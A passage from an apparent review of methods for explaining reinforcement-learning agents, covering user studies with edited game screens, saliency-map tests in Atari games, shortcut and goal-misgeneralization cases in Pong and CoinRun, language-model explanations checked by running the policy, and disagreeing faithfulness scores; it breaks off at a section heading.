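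Sixty people, in two groups of 30, watched a video of each agent clearing a screen of aliens. The researchers told them that one agent had a faulty sensor and asked which agent it was, and whether it was blind to the aliens, the shots, the ship or the barriers. Each participant then studied 20 screens, ten from each agent, in random order and without knowing which agent was playing. Each screen appeared beside an altered version, labelled with a different action, and a copy of the original with the changes highlighted. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. At the end they saw a chart of their ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

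One group saw generated edits. The other saw the nearest real frames from recorded play in which the agent had taken a different action.

| Group | Right agent | Wrong agent | Can't tell | Named the exact flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated edits, before | 17 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated edits, after | 27 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Real frames, before | 19 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Real frames, after | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

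Olson and colleagues write in one passage that both kinds of explanation helped people find the flawed agent, but the count in the real-frame group fell from 19 to 14, a drop that may be due to chance (p = 0.14). The group is still useful as a control because its members also got a second try, with the same original screens and the same kind of chart, so practice alone doesn't explain why the other group improved.

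After the videos, none of the 60 participants identified the exact flaw, which was that the agent couldn't see its own ship. Someone who guessed both answers would be right one time in eight, so about seven people should have named the ship by luck. People apparently found it hard to believe that an agent could play well without that information, and the generated edits changed the minds of 18 out of 30.

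But the participants had an easier task than someone checking a new agent before its release, because they knew that exactly one of two agents was faulty and that it was blind to one of four objects. Olson and colleagues could also choose a stronger edit setting for the flawed agent only because they knew which one it was.

It is also unclear how much the edited images contributed. When participants in the edits group were asked which part of the display they had relied on, their most common answer was "mostly highlights" (34% of responses). One wrote that the chart at the end had influenced the decision most. The study tested the edits, highlights and chart together, so a fair summary is that the combination works.

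### Three Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents on different rewards to find out whether edited images also help people understand agents that work properly. The first agent got the game's normal points, which are highest for eating ghosts while they are blue. The second got points only for eating power pills, and the third got a point for each step it survived.

For each agent, participants saw five typical screens with the action the agent took. The control group saw nothing else. The other two groups could move a slider that gradually turned each screen into an edited version, made with Olson and colleagues' method for one group and GANterfactual-RL for the other. Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy from a list of six: Pac-Man, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They got a point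 if they chose the object that the agent's reward favoured and no other object except Pac-Man.

The control group averaged 0.8 out of 3 points, compared with 1.18 for the group shown Olson and colleagues' edits and 1.65 for the group shown edits from GANterfactual-RL. Picking one object other than Pac-Man at random each time would give an average of 0.6, so the control group learned very little from watching typical play.

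The improvement with GANterfactual-RL is convincing (p = 0.001 against the control group), although uneven exclusions could have biased the comparison. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people per group and then excluded careless ones, including anyone who never looked at an edited image. That rule can't remove anyone from a group without edited images. They kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 in the GANterfactual-RL group. But even if all seven excluded people had scored zero, the GANterfactual-RL group's average would have been about 1.27, still well above 0.8.

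The evidence for Olson and colleagues' edits is weaker. Huber and colleagues expected these edits to mislead people, because most fail to produce the intended action, so they tested only whether the control group did better. It didn't (p = 0.953). A one-sided test in the other direction would have given a p-value of about 0.05, and a two-sided test about 0.1. They still conclude that these edits also improved understanding, which the test doesn't support.

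Participants also chose which of two agents should play for them, either to score as many points as possible or to survive as long as possible. Neither kind of edit helped them choose. Huber and colleagues suggest that people need to know the game well to do this. Many assume that an agent that survives longer will collect more points, but the agent trained to survive had the lowest average score, 944, against 2,036 for the agent trained on normal points. Someone could therefore understand that the agent avoids ghosts and still mistakenly choose it to score points.

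### Feeling informed

The edits didn't make people more satisfied either. On a five-point scale, satisfaction in the first task was 3.77 in the control group and significantly lower, at 3.20, with Olson and colleagues' edits. For GANterfactual-RL, Huber and colleagues tested only for an increase, but the p-value of 0.996 suggests that satisfaction was lower there too. Some participants complained about visual errors in the images.

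The group that learned most was no happier than the group that learned least. In Olson and colleagues' study, by contrast, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real frames and, as a group, did worse afterwards.

Researchers often evaluate explanations by asking people to rate them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated 85 counterfactual explanations on questions such as whether the explanation was satisfying. Such ratings measure plausibility. The two game studies suggest that they are a poor guide even to what people have learned, let alone to whether an explanation is faithful.

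### What a correct answer proves

Jacovi and Goldberg go further, arguing that even good user performance can't establish faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights punctuation when its answer is wrong, which helps users without being faithful. They conclude that researchers should not use user performance to evaluate faithfulness.

In that example, however, users judge whether the system's answer is right. Olson and colleagues asked about the agent itself, and they knew the answer because they had hidden the ship from it. If the edits had carried no information about the agent, 18 of 30 people could hardly have named a flaw that nobody had named before. Planting a flaw thus connects users' performance to the truth about the agent, a connection missing from Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

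This reply works, but it doesn't show that the explanations were true. A program given the identity of the object an agent can't see could draw pictures with random changes to all the other objects and caption each one with a random action. People would easily find the blind agent from these pictures, even though most of the captions would be false.

Olson and colleagues' method is closer to this than one might expect, because the two Space Invaders agents took the intended action on its edited images only about as often as they would by chance. This raises the question of how such images could expose the flaw.

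Huber and colleagues suggest that the editing method is good at leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. It never moved the flawed agent's ship, so a participant who ticked the objects that changed would give the ship few ticks for that agent. The nearest real frames hid the flaw because they often showed the ship somewhere else.

The strength of this evidence depends on how often the edits for a normal agent move the ship. If they move it half the time, ten edits in a row would leave it unmoved by chance about once in a thousand times. If they move it only one time in five, that would happen about 11% of the time, and a careful user would want more images. In either case, the evidence comes from the whole set of images and doesn't require any single caption to be true.

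The participants therefore learned something correct about what the agent's actions depend on, even though the images were mostly wrong about individual actions. This supports a claim about dependence, but not the claims that particular edits would flip the agent's action, which the dependence claim seems to rest on. So a successful user study can't replace running the agent on the edited images.

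The correct answers in Huber and colleagues' study are less certain than the one in Olson and colleagues' study, where the agent never received the ship's pixels and so couldn't respond to them. Huber and colleagues inferred their correct answers from the rewards, but an agent rewarded only for power pills may also have to avoid ghosts to reach the pills. A participant who picked both power pills and ghosts would get no point, even if the agent's actions depended heavily on both. Strictly speaking, the scores measure how well people could tell what each agent was rewarded for.

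### Which objects matter, and how the agent decides

In both studies, the answers were names of objects. "Ghosts" is the right answer for the agent that gets a point for every step it survives, whether its network predicts collisions or only compares a distance with a threshold, so a participant with a completely false idea of how the network works could get full marks.

Recruiting more participants would not fix this. To test whether people learn how an agent decides, researchers would have to build two agents with a known difference in their decision processes and ask people to identify it. If the two agents acted alike in every state, their counterfactual states would be identical, and people could only guess. If the agents acted differently in some states, edits of those states might help, but people would learn about the decision process only through the difference in behaviour.

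A more modest improvement would be to ask people what the agent will do in states they haven't seen. This would test whether they have learned a general pattern, which is what the dependence claim is about. Olson and colleagues decided against this because an earlier study had found that people sometimes did worse than chance at predicting the actions of game-playing agents, even with explanations. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking which change to a state would make the agent act differently. They point out that this is hard to use with counterfactual explanations, which usually contain the answer. Asking about a different state from the one explained would avoid the problem.

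Single edits may do poorly on such a test. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports a study in which people worked with a system that estimates house prices. Compared with no explanation, counterfactuals that gave an interval significantly improved people's understanding of the system, but those that gave a single alternative value did not. An interval covers many inputs, so people may learn more from it about how the output varies. However, house prices are much simpler than game screens, and nobody seems to have tried intervals with game-playing agents.

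### The story people read into an image

In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, participants watched an animation of moving geometric shapes and described the shapes as having emotions and intentions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2021), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people do the same with explanations of AI systems, adding beliefs and goals to the chain of causes that an explanation describes. In their view, the explanation must describe the causes accurately, and the system must also work the way people will naturally assume when they see the explanation. They call an explanation that meets both conditions *aligned*.

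The main example is a text classifier with two parts. A selector highlights some words, and a predictor sees only those words and chooses a category. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful, since the predictor sees nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in the position of the highlights, such as the beginning of the text for one category and the end for another. The predictor could then choose the right category without using the words' meaning. The highlights would be what the predictor used, but a reader would misunderstand how it used them.

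Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, and they tested whether it could happen in real systems. They trained another network to guess a system's decision from the pattern of highlights, without the words. For one system that sorts news articles into four categories, the network guessed correctly 35% of the time, against 25% by chance. The pattern therefore carries some information about the decision, though this result doesn't prove that the predictor uses it.

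People can misread edited game images in a similar way. In Olson and colleagues' study, a separate network drew the edited image, and the agent never received it. But participants were told in the tutorial that the researchers had "asked the AI" what the screen would need to look like for it to act differently, and that the highlights showed "where the AI is looking for change to occur." One participant in the real-frame group complained, "I couldn't get the AI's thoughts from it", which was reasonable given that participants had been told the AI was answering questions.

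The participants' story was therefore wrong about where the images came from, but it led many of them to the right object. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these explanations were useful but misaligned. Such a story can do harm when someone later relies on it for a different purpose. A user who thinks the conditions for moving right came from the agent itself will expect it to move right when they occur, but for most of these images it wouldn't.

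Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy for text classifiers is to let the model decide first, then choose some words as evidence, and check that the model makes the same decision from those words alone. For games, the equivalent is to run the policy on every edited screen before captioning it. The captions would then be true, but people might still assume that the agent is afraid of the ghost. A drier caption, such as "with this ghost deleted, the policy picks right," might help a little.

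Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that people might predict a system's outputs well from its explanations while being wrong about how it produces them, as when a selector makes the decision without people knowing. Even the prediction test that Olson and colleagues avoided wouldn't rule this out.

### Planting something other than blindness

User studies of counterfactual explanations for agents are still rare. Gajcin and colleagues, for example, left them to future work. Singh and colleagues recently ran such a study, in which they deliberately changed the environment instead of planting a flaw in the agent.

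Researchers trained agents to make coffee in a small game world that never changed. Then they moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agents failed. Seventy people watched videos of four such failures and tried to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. Everyone saw snapshots from the video, and 37 people also saw generated images of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. Those 37 found the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others, and reported more satisfaction and more trust in the agent.

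The effect is large, but it may have little to do with the policy. Singh and colleagues trained the image generator on the same unchanging world as the agents, so its images show roughly what that world looked like before the change. A participant could find the missing object by comparing two pictures. An old screenshot of the kitchen might have helped just as much, but the study didn't test this.

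In the most informative case, Singh and colleagues removed an object that the recipe didn't need. The agent did worse without it, so its actions must have depended on something irrelevant to the task. An explanation ought to reveal this kind of dependence, but only 27% of people found the cause with the generated images, compared with 3% without them.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, plan to test explanations on a wider range of planted faults. They note that no earlier study has compared explanation methods on a controlled set of malfunctions. In their proposed benchmark, an AI coding agent receives a broken agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair it. The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair recovers:

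(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance of a healthy agent − performance when broken).

They compare each method with repairs made without any explanation, so a method gets credit only for what it adds.

Some of their faults are much harder to identify than a hidden ship. In one small grid world, a large treasure is worth 10 points and a small one 1. An agent normally counts a reward k steps away at 0.99ᵏ of its value. One planted bug changes 0.99 to 0.3, so a large treasure five steps away counts for about 0.02 points, while a small one next to the agent counts for 0.3. Another bug cuts the large treasure's reward to 1.5. Either bug can produce an agent that stays near small treasures, but they need different repairs. In both cases, edited states might correctly show that the agent responds to small treasures nearby, but that wouldn't tell people which bug it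 has.

Rachum and colleagues have not yet run the benchmark. They predict that at least one method will make repairs worse for at least one bug, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They also accept that their artificial bugs may differ from those in real systems, and that results with an AI coding agent may not carry over to people. A high score wouldn't prove that the coding agent understood the bug, because it can retrain the broken agent and might restore its performance without identifying what was wrong.

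## Testing explanations by changing the agent's environment

To find out what Pac-Man would do without the ghost, a researcher can either erase the ghost from the picture the agent receives or remove it from the game and let the game draw a new picture. The two pictures might look the same to a person but can differ in ways that affect the agent. Only removing the ghost from the game lets the agent go on playing without it.

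### Editing the picture and editing the game

A video game keeps a record called the game state, which includes each object's position and speed and the current score. A drawing routine turns this record into pixels, and the agent's network turns the pixels into an action. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that saliency methods alter the pixels after the routine has drawn them. This can create a picture that no game state would produce, and the network's response to such a picture may mean little.

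Editing the game state avoids this problem. If the game runs for a few steps after the edit, all four frames the agent receives are consistent with each other. The researcher can also keep watching to see whether Pac-Man takes the whole fast path to the pill or only the first step. However, the researcher needs control over the game's internals. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can set every variable.

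They distinguish three classes of intervention, which change the pixels, the game state, or the "semantic concepts" (the features people use to describe the scene).

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding adversarial noise |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | mirroring the whole scene |
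| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | teleporting the player |

A fat-hand intervention is meant to change one thing but changes other relevant things too. For example, teleporting the player away from an enemy to test whether the enemy matters also changes the player's distance to every pill and exit. Whether an intervention is fat-hand depends on the concept under study. Sliding the wall of bricks sideways in Breakout preserves the gap in the wall but changes the gap's position relative to the ball.

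A generated counterfactual state doesn't fit neatly into any row. As in a distortion, the generator changes the pixels and not the game state, but the viewer sees a changed concept, such as a missing ghost. Sometimes the game could have produced the same picture, which makes the edit equivalent to a change in the game state. Such an edit is usually a fat-hand intervention, because generators tend to change many things at once. Sometimes no game state would produce the picture, as with the Seaquest image that contains two submarines. Elashkin and Grumberg's taxi explanations avoid both problems because their program edits the state variables directly.

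Small drawing errors can greatly affect how an agent plays. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) moved the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, a kind of change people often miss. Scores fell from 4,173 points to 475 for agents trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, but only from 1,406 to 1,158 for agents trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. A generator that redraws the shields slightly out of place could change some agents' actions for a reason that viewers may not notice.

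### Three tests of saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues first surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to make claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. All 46 treated a highlighted region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only 3 came with further evidence. For one, the researchers made maps from more runs of the game, and for the other two, they changed the scene. In Ms Pac-Man, for instance, they tested whether the agent had memorised its path by placing an extra pellet next to its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it.

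Some of the other claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could refute that. Atrey and colleagues suggest a fixed form for such claims: a certain concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A researcher can then change the concept in the game and check how the agent behaves. Atrey and colleagues did this for one agent in each of two games, using three kinds of saliency map.

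In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. According to a popular account, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. Saliency maps seem to support this, because they highlight the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues slid the wall to the left, and more salient when they slid it to the right. The pattern also changed when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. They concluded that the tunnel's salience depended heavily on location.

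This test compares two saliency maps and doesn't measure where the agent sent the ball. The agent might still aim at the tunnel in the mirrored scene, so the result undermines the map as evidence for the account but doesn't refute the account.

Amidar is a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or, since the game is deterministic, it might use the score to look up the next move in a memorised routine.

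Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward changed in all four cases, typically because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. With one kind of saliency map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations is statistically significant, but by the p-values in their appendix, three are. Even the highest correlation means that the change in saliency accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the change in reward.

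The experiment shows that the agent plays differently when the displayed score is wrong, which most onlookers would not have guessed. But it doesn't show why, because a wrong score could worsen play whether the agent treats the score as a sign of reward or uses it to look up moves.

In the game Amidar, saliency maps seemed to highlight enemies more when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or further away by hand. With maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between distance and saliency after these moves was close to zero for all five enemies (between −0.063 and 0.039).

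In saliency maps made by blurring patches, all five enemies were slightly more salient when they were nearer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues set the distance themselves, only one enemy still had a significant correlation, of −0.13. Something else, such as where on the board the encounters happened, may have linked distance and saliency in ordinary play. However, the other four enemies had smaller samples in this test, so it could have missed a weak effect. The test also measured only saliency, so it does not show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

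### What carries over to counterfactual edits

Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps rather than counterfactual states, so their results don't carry over directly. Their main finding was that brightness in a saliency map is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. This doesn't apply to an edited state that someone has run through the policy, because running it shows which action the agent takes.

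The tunnel result suggests that an edit's effect on the agent may also depend on location. If deleting a ghost sends Pac-Man right in one corridor, deleting it in the mirror image of that maze should send him left. If it doesn't, the first edit showed only how the agent behaves in that corridor, not how it responds to ghosts in general. Nobody seems to have applied this check to counterfactual images, although it needs only a mirrored copy of each pair.

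The score result also applies here. An agent can depend on something that nobody thinks to edit, and one confirmed dependence can fit several accounts of how the agent works. The criticism of untestable words applies too, because "afraid" is no easier to refute than "misunderstood".

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses separately. A counterfactual state confirmed by running the policy is a better starting point, because it includes the result of one experiment.

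### Pong agents that follow the wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose decisions people can read. One program lists the objects on the screen, another calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and a decision tree picks the action from those relations. They tested an agent on Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Its tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's and largely ignored the ball, though an onlooker would assume that a good agent watches it.

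The shortcut works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Saliency maps had not revealed this. When Delfosse and colleagues made such maps for ordinary deep networks, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch. An earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), found that its Pong agent attended to little besides its own paddle while the ball approached. It concluded that the agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. That may well have been right, but the map didn't highlight the opponent's paddle.

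Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. Both the deep networks and the readable agents dropped to random-level play. Readable agents with no information about the opponent could play both versions, so the game doesn't require seeing the opponent.

Blüml and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, repeated the test with more algorithms. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so they edited Pong's memory as it ran. Whenever the ball was moving towards the agent, their program held the opponent still by repeatedly overwriting its vertical position with the previous value. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

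| Training algorithm | Original game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

The altered version of Pong is not harder for people. Blüml and colleagues had people practise one of 15 games and then play an altered version of it, and average scores rose on 13 of the games, including Pong. In the altered Pong, five of the six kinds of agent went from winning to losing heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, had a small drop that is within the margin of error. Training therefore doesn't always produce the shortcut, and a finding about one Pong agent may not hold for another.

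A drop in score may mean that the agents use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. It may also mean that they play badly when they see something unfamiliar, since the opponent's paddle was rarely far from the ball's height in training. A better test would hold the ball still and move only the opponent's paddle up and down. If the agent's paddle followed, the stand-in explanation would be the better one, and if it moved erratically, unfamiliarity would be. The decision tree already shows which explanation is right for the readable agents, but the evidence for the deep networks is less direct.

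### CoinRun agents that run past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. During training, the agents appeared to be pursuing the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided obstacles competently while pursuing the wrong goal.

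Counting how often the agent got the coin would have hidden much of this, because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this comparison predicts, so they may not have ignored it completely.

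Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

Even "it goes to the end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent could be heading right or looking for the tall wall. Further tests by Langosco and colleagues suggested it was heading right. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Its behaviour in training had been consistent with both looking for a line and looking for something yellow.

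### Edits that would have exposed the errors

In both games, the feature an observer would expect the agent to use almost always appeared together with the one it did use. Only an edit that separates the two can show which one matters. For simplicity, the table treats the Pong agent as responding only to the opponent's paddle and the CoinRun agent as always heading right. It compares what these agents would do with what agents that used the expected features would do.

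| Edit | Agent that uses the ball or coin | Agent with the shortcut | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: move the ball and the opponent's paddle together | changes direction | changes direction | no |
| Pong: move only the ball | changes direction | no change | yes |
| Pong: move only the opponent's paddle | no change | changes direction | yes |
| CoinRun: move the coin nearer, still on the right | keeps going right | keeps going right | no |
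| CoinRun: delete the coin | may go right to look for it | keeps going right | no |
| CoinRun: put the coin behind the character | turns back | keeps going right | yes |

A counterfactual explanation shows only edits that change the agent's action. Of the three edits that expose an error, only moving the opponent's paddle changes the action of the agent with the shortcut. A single counterfactual explanation could therefore reveal the Pong error but not the CoinRun error, because the edit that exposes the CoinRun error leaves the action unchanged. After seeing many images, a careful user might notice that the coin never changes, as people did with the ship in Space Invaders.

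Whether a counterfactual would reveal the Pong error depends on how the search works. Suppose the agent's paddle is at height 50, and the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at 60, so the agent moves up. To make it move down, the opponent's paddle has to drop to 49, a change of 11. Moving the ball down as well would double the size of the edit without affecting the action, so an exact search for the smallest edit would move only the paddle. The result would look odd, but it would show the viewer that the agent follows the opponent's paddle instead of the ball.

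A generator trained on recorded play would probably move both the ball and the opponent's paddle, because the two are nearly always at the same height in its training images. The image would look realistic, and running the policy on it would confirm that the action changes. The viewer would conclude that the agent was following the ball.

Even an edit that separates the two features covers only one moment of play. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining single actions is too narrow when the question is about a recurring pattern. They imagine a music service that plays *The Final Countdown* in response to 10% of requests. The pattern needs explaining even though no single choice of the song does. They define a behaviour by a function m that gives each policy π a number, m(π), which is higher when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

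For Pong, a researcher could collect screens on which the agent's paddle is at a height between the ball and the opponent's paddle. The measure m(π) would be the average probability that the agent moves towards the opponent's height. A value near 1 would support the claim that the agent uses the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, and a value near 0 would suggest that it follows the ball. This would test whether the agent depends on the opponent's paddle more directly than a drop in score, which is also affected by everything that happens later in the game.

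### Letting the policy check a written explanation

Kim and colleagues use edits to check a language model's explanations of an agent. The language model drafts an explanation using several tools, including feature-importance scores and a summary of key moments in the game. It then splits the draft into claims and plans up to three tests for each doubtful one. Each test either edits the state or searches for a counterfactual. The system runs the agent's policy on the edited states and keeps, rewrites or drops each claim according to the results.

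Kim and colleagues call state editing and counterfactual search "inherently faithful" tools. If a tool reports that the agent would do *a* in the edited state, we can check by running the policy in that state. Importance scores are not inherently faithful, because they come from intermediate calculations and no single run of the policy can confirm them.

They tested the system on three agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents receive 104 named features instead of a picture, so an edit can change one feature without changing the others. Because their rewards differ, one agent seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question, such as why the agent doesn't run away from monsters.

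The main measure is a form of simulatability, which is how well someone given an explanation can predict the policy's behaviour on new inputs. Here, another language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each with an edit to the state and the action that the explanation implies. The policy then runs on the edited states, and the share of correct predictions is the simulation accuracy. Language models also rate each explanation's fluency.

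| How the system produced the explanation | Simulation accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Planned use of tools, no checking | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with the model reconsidering its draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims tested on the policy | 0.46 | 0.97 |

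Three of the systems wrote almost perfectly fluent explanations, but fewer than one in five of the predictions drawn from them came true. Fluency is one part of plausibility, and here it did not indicate behavioural faithfulness.

The gain also seems to come from the tests rather than from rewriting. Starting from the same drafts, Kim and colleagues either tested the claims or only asked the language model to reflect on them. Testing raised accuracy by 0.22 more than reflection and did better in 34 of the 41 scenarios. They acknowledge that they did not compare their method with a system that makes just as many extra queries to the policy without aiming them at particular claims.

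### What the simulation score measures

The score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions failed. It does not measure the share of true statements in an explanation. Each explanation also has different tests, because the predictions come from the explanation itself. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may have easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy.

The comparison may also favour the system with testing because its explanations can include the results of its own tests, for example that the agent would still collect wood if its inventory were empty. The predictor can restate such a result as a prediction that is certain to be correct. In a separate experiment on medical, credit and criminal-justice data, Kim and colleagues gave less weight to predictions that copied an edit from the explanation, but they mention no such rule when describing the Crafter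 scoring. Some of the rise from 0.20 to 0.46 may therefore come from explanations that repeat test results rather than from a better account of the agent's habits.

The scores also depend on which model makes the predictions. With a smaller language model, the system with testing scored only 0.28, though the next best scored 0.17. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether people could predict the agents any better.

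The other data also show how a high score can come from background knowledge. The language model without tools scored highest on them, at 0.74, where guessing would give about 0.5. It could often predict the classifiers because it already knew, for instance, that high blood glucose goes with diabetes. When Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers, the model without tools fell behind the system that tests its claims. Background knowledge could also raise scores in a familiar game. Someone who knows Pac-Man will predict that an agent avoids ghosts, whatever explanation they read, so simulatability is most informative for agents with unusual habits.

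### How far "inherently faithful" goes

"Inherently faithful" is accurate for the claim that an edit flips the agent's action. Kim and colleagues sensibly add that a test should count as inconclusive if the state is impossible or the edit changes several meaningful things at once.

The tools give partial support to claims that an action depends on a particular feature, and the strength of that support depends on which edits the language model chooses. For example, the system might test the claim that a Pong agent moves up because the ball is above it, when the agent actually follows the opponent's paddle. If the test moves only the ball, the agent doesn't react, and the system correctly rejects the claim. If the test also moves the paddle, the agent changes direction, and the system may accept the false claim.

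The system can also reject true claims when more than one cause is enough to produce the action. If either of two nearby zombies would make the agent flee, the agent would still flee after a test removed one, and the system would wrongly reject the claim that the removed zombie mattered.

The simulation test tries five more edits per explanation, but all five start from the same state. High accuracy across the 41 scenarios would be good evidence that the method tends to correctly describe what the agent's action depends on. It wouldn't show that any particular dependence holds throughout the game.

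The tools test only the policy's actions, so they don't show how the agent chooses them. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the system gives different explanations for two agents that take the same action in the same state. It can do this only because the agents behave differently in other states.

Kim and colleagues largely accept these limits. They say in their appendix that an inherently faithful tool need not give "a complete account of the model's internal mechanism", and that an accepted counterfactual doesn't prove a unique cause or a stable rule. But readers can easily take "inherently faithful" to mean more than this, especially when the claim under test is that an agent "prioritized" something. "Behaviourally faithful in the tested states" would be a more accurate label, though a clumsier one.

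Of the cases here, only the Pong case includes direct evidence about a decision process. Delfosse and colleagues got that evidence by reading the decision tree, and only then changed the game to check what they had found.

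## Faithfulness scores and agents that explain themselves in words

Neural network policies are usually harder to read than decision trees, so researchers often give each explanation a faithfulness score, calculated by changing the input and measuring how the output changes. There are many such scores, and they can rank the same two explanations differently.

### Three scores for one decision

Most of these scores assess explanations that pick out parts of the input. A *rationale* R is a set of features that supposedly mattered, and an *attribution* φ gives every feature a number. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output in question, such as the probability of the chosen action. Shanklin and colleagues compare three measures:

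- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). Lower is better, because the named features should be enough to preserve the output.
- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with R removed). Higher is better, because the output should suffer without the named features.
- **Infidelity** = the average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over a chosen set of changes I. Here φ·I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, and the square bracket is the actual drop. Lower is better.

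Suppose Pac-Man turns left with probability 0.9. There is a ghost on the right, a pill on the left, and an open gate on the way to the pill. Removing the open gate from the list of features means closing the gate.

| What is present | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|
| ghost, pill, open gate | 0.9 |
| pill, open gate | 0.8 |
| ghost, open gate | 0.6 |
| ghost, pill | 0.6 |
| ghost only | 0.5 |
| pill only | 0.3 |

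Two people explain the turn. One says "because of the ghost" and the other "because of the pill".

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Pill | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |

The ghost scores higher on sufficiency and the pill scores higher on comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. The ghost alone makes a left turn fairly likely, whereas the pill has little effect when the gate is closed. But with the gate open, the agent would probably go left for the pill even without the ghost.

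Infidelity depends on which changes the researcher includes. If each change removes only one thing, an attribution of 0.1 to the ghost, 0.3 to the pill and 0.3 to the gate has a perfect score of 0. The same attribution predicts a drop of 0.6 when the pill and the open gate disappear together, but the actual drop is 0.4.

Shanklin and colleagues build a four-feature model for which any two of the three measures rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the measures can disagree even when the model isn't strange.

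### What "because of the ghost" leaves open

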